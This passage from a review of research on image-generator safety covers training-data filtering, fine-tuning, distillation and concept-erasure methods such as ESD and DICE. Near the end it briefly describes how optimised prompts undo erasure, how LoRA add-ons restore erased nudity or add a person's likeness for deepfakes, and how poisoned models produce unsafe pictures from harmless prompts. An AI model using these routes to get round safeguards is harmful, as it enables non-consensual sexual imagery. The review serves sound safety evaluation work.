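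As with filters and generators, there may be no exact way to divide the blame between the encoder and the generator for these prompts, because an unsafe picture needs both an encoder that conveys the request and a generator that can draw it. Harmless prompts would be a better test of what each part adds, but the 1,000 in the study produced too few flagged pictures to compare.

### Harm assembled from harmless parts

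Friedrich and colleagues think the generator may compose unsafe pictures from safe ones. It could learn about kitchen knives from pictures of cooking, torn shirts from fashion photographs and red stains from spilled wine, then combine them into a picture of a stabbing. Image generators routinely combine concepts this way for harmless requests, and can draw an otter playing a cello even if no training picture shows one.

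If this is what happens, no filter on the training images could remove all the harm. Every picture in the example would rightly pass, and a developer couldn't exclude knives and red liquids without losing many ordinary scenes.

Composition is still a hypothesis, because the team reached it mainly by casting doubt on other explanations and did not test it directly. It also fits some harms better than others. In a check shortly before the end of training, the 0% model produced 609 unsafe pictures from 4,000 prompts. Nudity prompts accounted for 154 of these and violence prompts for 129. Each category makes up about a tenth of the prompts, so roughly four in ten nudity prompts and three in ten violence prompts gave an unsafe picture.

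A violent scene is easy to imagine as a combination of innocent parts, but nudity is harder to explain this way because pictures of clothed people don't show what is under the clothes. Nude training images that the classifiers missed, or pictures of statues that they rightly passed, may explain those results better. LlavaGuard may also have flagged people who were only lightly dressed. Someone would have to look at the 154 pictures to see how much nudity they contain.

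Some indirect evidence comes from art. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained a model on 9.1 million photographs after removing paintings, drawings and illustrations. They used a text encoder trained only on text, so it had not been trained on paintings either. They then trained the model further on 9 to 50 paintings by one artist, and repeated this for 17 artists.

The model learned to imitate the artists well. In 76.2% of comparisons, people judged its pictures closer to the artist's style than those from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on many paintings and given the artist's name in the prompt. When the team traced which training images had influenced three of the model's pictures, ordinary photographs ranked highest for the Matisse and Lichtenstein imitations, while the example paintings ranked highest for the Picasso imitation. The model seems to have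 learned much of what it needed for imitating the artists from photographs.

This only partly supports composition, because the model still needed some paintings. Another method, StyleAligned, copies the style of a reference picture without further training. Its style score was 0.47 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 0.22 with the model trained on photographs. Gaps in the training data therefore limited the model until someone supplied examples.

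The photographs also contained some art. Ren and colleagues checked 10,000 of them by hand and found artwork in about 70, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. They found no paintings, but given the sample size, the full collection could still contain up to about 2,700.

The study gives more reason to worry about whether filtering lasts. If harmful content behaves like artistic style, training an open-weight model on a few dozen pictures might be enough to restore its ability to produce what the developer had removed from its training data. Ren and colleagues didn't test this, and a model may find it easier or harder to learn a new painting style than to learn to draw an injury.

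A team could test composition directly by removing the harmless parts from the training data. It could train one model on images that all four classifiers had passed and another on the same images without any red liquids. If the second model drew far fewer bloody scenes but just as many rifles, composition would be a good explanation for the blood. The team would also have to check that the second model could still draw other red things, such as apples and buses, because it might just have become worse at drawing red.

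### How far the results apply

The experiment measures harm as classifiers define it, and it used LlavaGuard both to select the training images and to classify the outputs. A model trained without the images that LlavaGuard flags might get a better safety rating from LlavaGuard than from people. The other three classifiers also found fewer unsafe outputs after filtering, so this overlap is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

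Ordinary use would include far fewer adversarial prompts than the 90% in this test. If 1% of a million requests were adversarial, filtering the training data from 1.2% contamination to 0% would reduce the unsafe pictures from those 10,000 requests by about 450, from 2,280 to 1,830. Almost all of those 450 pictures would have gone to people who asked for something unsafe.

Black Forest Labs, the first author's employer, also provided computing resources, and its FLUX models produced most of the training pictures. A developer might welcome the finding that contamination has no visible effect on ordinary users, which is also one of the less certain findings. Other results are less convenient for a developer, particularly the 13.6% that remains after strict filtering. The team has released its models and safety labels to researchers who apply for access, so others can check both results.

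No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest earlier comparison comes from OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. In 2022 the company trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on unfiltered data and one on data without the images that OpenAI's classifiers had marked as violent or sexual. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it. This matches the direction of the effect in *No Safe Dose* but can't confirm its size, because OpenAI published no rates.

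OpenAI also found a drawback of filtering that Friedrich and colleagues' tests could have missed. The unfiltered model generated more men than women when prompted for a picture of a chief executive, and the filtered model generated almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by 6%, perhaps because the collection showed women in sexual contexts more often. OpenAI largely corrected this effect by giving more weight in training to the kinds of pictures that the filters had removed too often.

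*No Safe Dose* reports that filtering caused no measurable drop in automatic scores for picture quality, agreement with the prompt and human preference. Those scores could miss a change in who appears in the pictures, so a developer should check for that separately before concluding that a filter has no drawbacks.

OpenAI's filters were also deliberately broad. They removed about 5% of the dataset, although most of those images broke none of the company's rules. OpenAI preferred to lose good images because it could more easily teach a model something new later than make it forget something it had learned. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company extended the same approach to DALL·E 3 and also removed some hate symbols.

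These documents show that developers filter their training data, but not how much difference filtering makes in a released model. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that developers rarely disclose details of their training data, and its researchers had to choose their own cut-off when filtering a public collection for sexual images. A developer could show the effect of its filter by training two small versions of a model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and publishing how often each produces each kind of harmful output.

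## How later changes to a model alter what it produces

A generator's tendency to produce harmful pictures can change after its initial training ends. Developers often train a model further to make its pictures more attractive, and they may release a faster version or try to remove unwanted abilities. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also change it.

### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

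Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on Alchemist, a small public collection of attractive pictures, about 3,100 of which were still available. All four of the team's classifiers rated the collection entirely safe, but the unsafe rate rose for every model after fine-tuning.

| Contamination rate | Initial training images | Unsafe before fine-tuning | Unsafe after | Rise in points |
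|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 million | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 21.5% | 29.3% | 7.8 |
| 1.2% | 100,000 | 23.5% | 33.1% | 9.6 |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 26.2% | 30.2% | 4.0 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the benefit of filtering the original collection. The filtered model's unsafe rate was four points below the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.3 points below afterwards. The table has only one fine-tuned model per row, so the 1.3-point gap could be chance. The filtered model's rise to 25.3% is less likely to be chance, because the team also trained copies on the same filtered images with different seeds, and the highest rate among them before fine-tuning was 20.1%.

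Overtraining could have caused some of the rise. The team trained the model for 20,000 steps, showing it each picture about 1,600 times. When they repeated this schedule with the SafeCLIP text encoder, the pictures developed visual faults that the judge flagged as unsafe. When they cut training to 1,000 steps, the rate for the filtered model with its usual encoder still rose from 15.8% to 24.5% on a sample of 4,000 prompts. Visual faults from overtraining are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise.

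In the shorter run, the SafeCLIP model's rate doubled from 9.2% to 18.6%, but it stayed about six points below the other model's, compared with six to seven points below before fine-tuning. The choice of encoder may therefore be a more durable safeguard than filtering the training images, although the team tried only one fine-tuning collection.

Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on attractive pictures makes a model more capable and its output more realistic, which raises the measured unsafe rate regardless of what the fine-tuning pictures show. A model that draws hands and faces better will also draw a convincing stabbing more often. But this explanation is incomplete, because the unsafe rate fell during initial training as the pictures improved. Both the earlier fall and the later rise could occur if figures in crude pictures look injured or distorted, while polished pictures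 show the requested harm more clearly.

The team could test this explanation by fine-tuning a second copy on 3,100 ordinary pictures from its original filtered collection. If that copy's unsafe rate rose just as much, the cause would be further training on a small collection, not the attractiveness of the pictures. If only the Alchemist copy's rate rose, matched harmful and harmless prompts, like those suggested earlier for old and new models, would help show whether greater capability was the cause. People would also need to check the flagged pictures, since a classifier may recognise the same injury more easily in a sharper picture.

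### Faster models

Generating a picture in 28 or 50 steps is slow, so developers also release models that need only one to four. They usually make these by few-step distillation, which trains a fast "student" model to imitate a slower "teacher". The student typically starts as a copy of the teacher and learns to cover many of the teacher's small steps in one large step.

Lior Ziv and Mahmood Sharif compared two such pairs in *Haste Makes Waste?*. They generated five pictures with each model for each of 1,000 explicit prompts. They then checked the pictures with NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and with the filter that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion.

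| Model | Steps | Pictures flagged by NudeNet | Prompts with at least one of five flagged by NudeNet | Pictures flagged by Stable Diffusion's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (teacher) | 28 | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo (student) | 4 | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev (teacher) | 50 | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 4 | 32.8% | 63.9% | 70.7% |

Both students produced more nudity than their teachers, according to both judges. Much of the increase came from prompts that already produced some nudity with the teacher. Among prompts with at least one flagged picture, SD3.5 Large averaged 2.3 flagged pictures out of five, and its student, Turbo, averaged 2.8. This is consistent with the student making less varied pictures, a known risk of distillation.

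Changing the number of steps had a smaller effect when the model stayed the same. Cutting SD3.5 Large from 28 steps to 16 raised its NudeNet rate from 24.3% to 24.9%, which could be chance. Cutting FLUX.1-dev from 50 to 16 raised its rate from 25.6% to 28.1%. Both increases are well below the seven- or eight-point gaps between the students and their teachers. Ziv and Sharif chose 16 steps because full-step models still produce coherent images at that number, so the effect of cutting the teachers to four steps is unknown.

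In another test, they generated pictures from a single suggestive prompt and used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures were to the word "nudity". The average similarity rose by about 9% when FLUX.1-dev went from 50 steps to 8, and by about 7% when Turbo went from 8 steps to one. CLIP similarity is an indirect measure, so these percentages don't mean that 9% or 7% more of the pictures contained nudity.

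The FLUX comparison varies more than speed. Ziv and Sharif made FLUX SCFM by training FLUX.1-dev further on photographs with low scores for sexual content. As in the Alchemist experiment, the unsafe rate rose even though the new training pictures were meant to be safe. They also followed the recommended settings, running FLUX SCFM at a guidance scale of 5 and FLUX.1-dev at 3.5. Stronger guidance makes a model follow explicit prompts more closely, so it may explain part of the gap. Running both models at the same scale would help separate these effects, as would training a copy of FLUX.1-dev on the same photographs without teaching it to take larger steps.

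A third fast model, FLUX.1-schnell, had a NudeNet rate of 23.5%, slightly lower than FLUX.1-dev's. Its developer hasn't disclosed which model it was distilled from, so the comparison can't show what effect distillation had.

### Why another study found Turbo safer

Leng and colleagues found the opposite for SD3.5. On their 30 long prompts, 28.0% of SD3.5 Large's images were unsafe, compared with 20.0% of Turbo's. Turbo also made fewer damaged images, so those don't explain its lower rate.

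Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of classifier. Leng and colleagues' second classifier scored Turbo higher than SD3.5 Large on three of their five prompt sets. Weighting each set by its number of prompts gives 13.4% for Turbo and 10.9% for SD3.5 Large. However, this classifier agreed with people less often than the Moderation API did, and the original result came from the Moderation API.

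The kind of harm may matter more. Ziv and Sharif's main comparison covers only nudity, while Leng and colleagues also counted violence, hate, disturbing scenes and political content. Ziv and Sharif tested violence separately with prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt and report the results in their appendix. Q16 flagged 56.4% of Turbo's pictures, compared with 62.3% for its teacher, SD3.5 Large. In the FLUX pair, it flagged more of the student's pictures (59.7%) than the teacher's (54.6%).

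Distillation may therefore have made SD3.5 more likely to produce nudity and less likely to produce violence. Leng and colleagues also found that the Moderation API rated Turbo safer on all five prompt sets after a detector of sexual and other unsafe images had removed some of the pictures. This result fits if the detector caught mostly nudity, because the remaining pictures would then have shown mainly other harms. Scoring both models on the same prompts with the same judge, and reporting each kind of harm separately, would settle the question.

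### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure tries to make a trained model forget how to draw something. A common method, called ESD, uses the difference between what the model does with the name of a concept and what it does with an empty prompt. In the notation used earlier for a generation step, it trains the edited model towards

$$u_{\text{new}}(x_t,t,c)\approx u(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\bigl[u(x_t,t,c)-u(x_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

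Here $u$ is the original network, $c$ is the concept, such as "nudity", $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $\eta$ sets the strength. The part in brackets is the direction in which the concept pushes the half-formed picture. Suppose the original network's velocity for one number in the picture is 2 with the empty prompt and 5 with the concept, a difference of 3. With $\eta=1$, the edited model learns a velocity of 2 − 3 = −1 for the concept, so the word now pushes the picture away from nudity.

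Other methods calculate changes to the weights directly. Zhang and colleagues tested three of these on SD 1.4, using T2I-RiskyPrompt and the same two-picture rule as in their other tests.

| Method | Violence | Copyright | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.742 | 0.826 | 0.914 |
| UCE | 0.375 | 0.545 | 0.239 |
| RECE | 0.200 | model unusable | model unusable |
| SPEED | 0.364 | 0.854 | 0.201 |

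Results depended heavily on the kind of content. SPEED removed more than three quarters of the successes for political content and none of those for copyright. Zhang and colleagues say copyright is harder because cartoon characters don't look much alike and each can appear in many forms.

The violence scores come from models modified to stop producing pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activity all at once. The pornography score started at 0.976, and the second-best defence the team tested still left it at 0.190. The team found that retraining the model generally worked better against several kinds of harm than editing it directly.

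Stronger erasure tended to do more damage to ordinary pictures. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP scores to measure how well pictures matched their prompts. The unedited model scored 30.97, compared with 29.65 for UCE and 28.35 for RECE, which had removed more of the violence than UCE. MACE, a retraining method that worked well against most kinds of harm, scored 25.08. But for copyright, another retraining method, TRCE, left fewer successes than MACE (0.157 against 0.281) and kept a much better CLIP score (30.40 against 23.91).

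After a concept is erased from a model, testers should check harmless requests related to that concept as well as unrelated ones. The model's average score over everyday captions could stay high even if it could no longer draw a breastfeeding mother or a classical statue.

### Why erasure works less well on fast models

Ziv and Sharif applied three erasure methods to each teacher and student. The table gives the share of pictures in which NudeNet detected nudity, with the reduction relative to the unerased model in brackets.

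| Model | No erasure | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 24.3% | 8.2% (66%) | 14.8% (39%) | 18.5% (24%) |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | 32.3% | 15.0% (53%) | 29.9% (7%) | 22.5% (30%) |
| FLUX.1-dev | 25.6% | 5.7% (78%) | 8.2% (68%) | 21.1% (18%) |
| FLUX SCFM | 32.8% | 8.4% (74%) | 16.3% (50%) | 27.8% (15%) |

After erasure, every student still produced more nudity than its teacher, but the students had also produced more beforehand. Ziv and Sharif take the higher remaining levels as evidence that fast models are harder to erase from. Measured by how much nudity fell, EraseAnything worked clearly worse on both students, ESD worked somewhat worse on Turbo, and UCE worked slightly better on Turbo than on its teacher.

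In FLUX.1-dev and SD3.5 Large, there was no sign of a direct conflict between training a model to be fast and training it to forget. The two kinds of training pushed the weights in almost unrelated directions rather than opposite ones, with an average cosine similarity near zero.

They also found that small changes to the weights affected Turbo's predictions about 2.3 times as much as its teacher's, so an edit can more easily disturb the rest of the model. The direction that ESD relies on had changed too. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, Turbo's direction for nudity scored 0.30 against its teacher's, and FLUX.1-schnell's scored 0.07 against FLUX.1-dev's. FLUX SCFM, which had a lighter form of distillation, scored 0.64 and was hardly more sensitive to weight changes than its teacher.

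Guidance may be part of the reason. A teacher model such as SD3.5 Large applies guidance as a separate calculation at each step, while Turbo was trained to produce the guided result directly. Turbo's prediction for a concept therefore already includes the effect of guidance, in an unknown amount. When Ziv and Sharif raised the guidance scale on FLUX.1-dev from 1 to 3.5, the nudity direction became 3.6 times as long.

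Erasing with the guidance scale set to 1 should help if this extra length is the main problem, but when the researchers tried it with EraseAnything, 26.3% nudity remained in FLUX SCFM instead of 16.3%. They say the two differences accompany the failure and don't claim to have proved the cause.

Their own method, DICE, changes the erasure training. Ordinary methods often train on half-formed pictures from the model's own generation process. When that process has only four steps, many of these pictures are close to pure noise, where the fast models are most sensitive. DICE instead trains on finished pictures with noise added, using every noise level equally often. It also discourages attention to the concept's name and penalises changes that move the model's predictions away from those of the original fast model.

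| Model | NudeNet, no erasure | NudeNet, best earlier method | NudeNet, DICE | Stable Diffusion's filter, DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | 0.323 | 0.150 | 0.032 | 0.431 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.235 | 0.161 | 0.046 | 0.269 |
| FLUX SCFM | 0.328 | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.422 |

DICE beat the four earlier methods on all three models, but the size of the improvement depends on which detector measures it. On Turbo, it removed 90% of the nudity that NudeNet found, yet Stable Diffusion's filter still flagged 43% of the pictures, down from 66%. The filter compares whole pictures with unsafe concepts, so it may be flagging suggestive poses without nudity. Nobody checked the pictures by eye, so NudeNet may also have missed some nudity.

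Repeated tries also make nudity more likely. With DICE on FLUX.1-schnell, 17.0% of prompts still produced nudity in at least one of five pictures. Prompts optimised to undo erasure succeeded against DICE between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the model and method.

At four steps, DICE made ordinary pictures only slightly worse. A score trained on human preferences fell from 0.2909 to 0.2887 for FLUX.1-schnell and from 0.2874 to 0.2830 for Turbo. At one step, Turbo's score fell more, from 0.2551 to 0.2425. All these results come from the team that designed DICE, and they cover only nudity and violence.

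### Add-ons and altered copies

DICE stores its changes in a LoRA, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts a model without replacing its weights. A layer with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 outputs has nine million weights. A LoRA of rank 64 represents a change to all of them as the product of two thin tables that hold 384,000 numbers in total. The file is small enough to share easily, and anyone with a compatible model can load it.

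People can use the same technique to add content. A LoRA trained on photographs of one person can enable a model to reproduce that person's face, and another can restore its ability to draw nudity after the developer removed it. DICE's LoRA takes about five minutes to train on one high-end graphics processor, although one for a person's face might take longer. Leng and colleagues list non-consensual sexual images among the growing misuses of synthetic pictures. They also cite *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, which covers the rise of accessible generators for such images.

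When someone makes a sexual deepfake with an add-on, there may be no filter to evade, and the released model may have been unable to make the picture alone. Suppose a model can draw nudity but not a particular teacher's likeness. An add-on supplies it, and the model supplies the rest. The picture requires both, so there is no exact way to divide the blame between them, as with filters and generators.

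A tester can still measure what the add-on changes by running the same prompts and seeds with and without it. The judge should score nudity and likeness separately. Suppose the original model draws nudity in 60% of pictures and a recognisable likeness in none, and the add-on raises likeness to 80% while leaving nudity at 60%. The add-on has then supplied only the likeness, because the model could already draw nudity. If the released model had been unable to draw nudity, the user would have had to find or train a second add-on for it.

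The number of add-ons on a website, or of their downloads, doesn't measure how many deepfakes people make, because one download could lead to thousands of pictures or none. These counts are also a poor guide to how prone the underlying model is to producing harmful images, since people may choose a model for its picture quality or because it runs on a home computer.

Someone can also alter a model to harm unsuspecting people. Leng and colleagues cite research in which poisoned models produced unsafe pictures from harmless prompts.

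### What developers do before release

Black Forest Labs says that it fine-tunes its FLUX.2 models for safety and has the firm Cinder test them. It reports 77% to 98% fewer failures, but how many remain depends on how many there were before. If an earlier version had failed 40 tests in 100, a 77% reduction would leave about nine failures and a 98% reduction about one. If it had failed four, a 77% reduction would leave about one.

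The results also apply only to the version that Cinder tested. A developer that makes a model safer and then distils it needs to test the fast version separately, because the same safety treatment can affect the two versions very differently. ESD left nudity in 5.7% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures but in 17.9% of FLUX.1-schnell's, although schnell's rate was slightly lower before treatment.

Developers of open-weight models can't control what users do after release, but they can test some of the likely changes first. Based on the Alchemist experiment, they could fine-tune a copy of the finished model on a few thousand attractive, harmless pictures and repeat the safety tests. If the rate of unsafe outputs jumps, users could unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards by trying to make its pictures look better.
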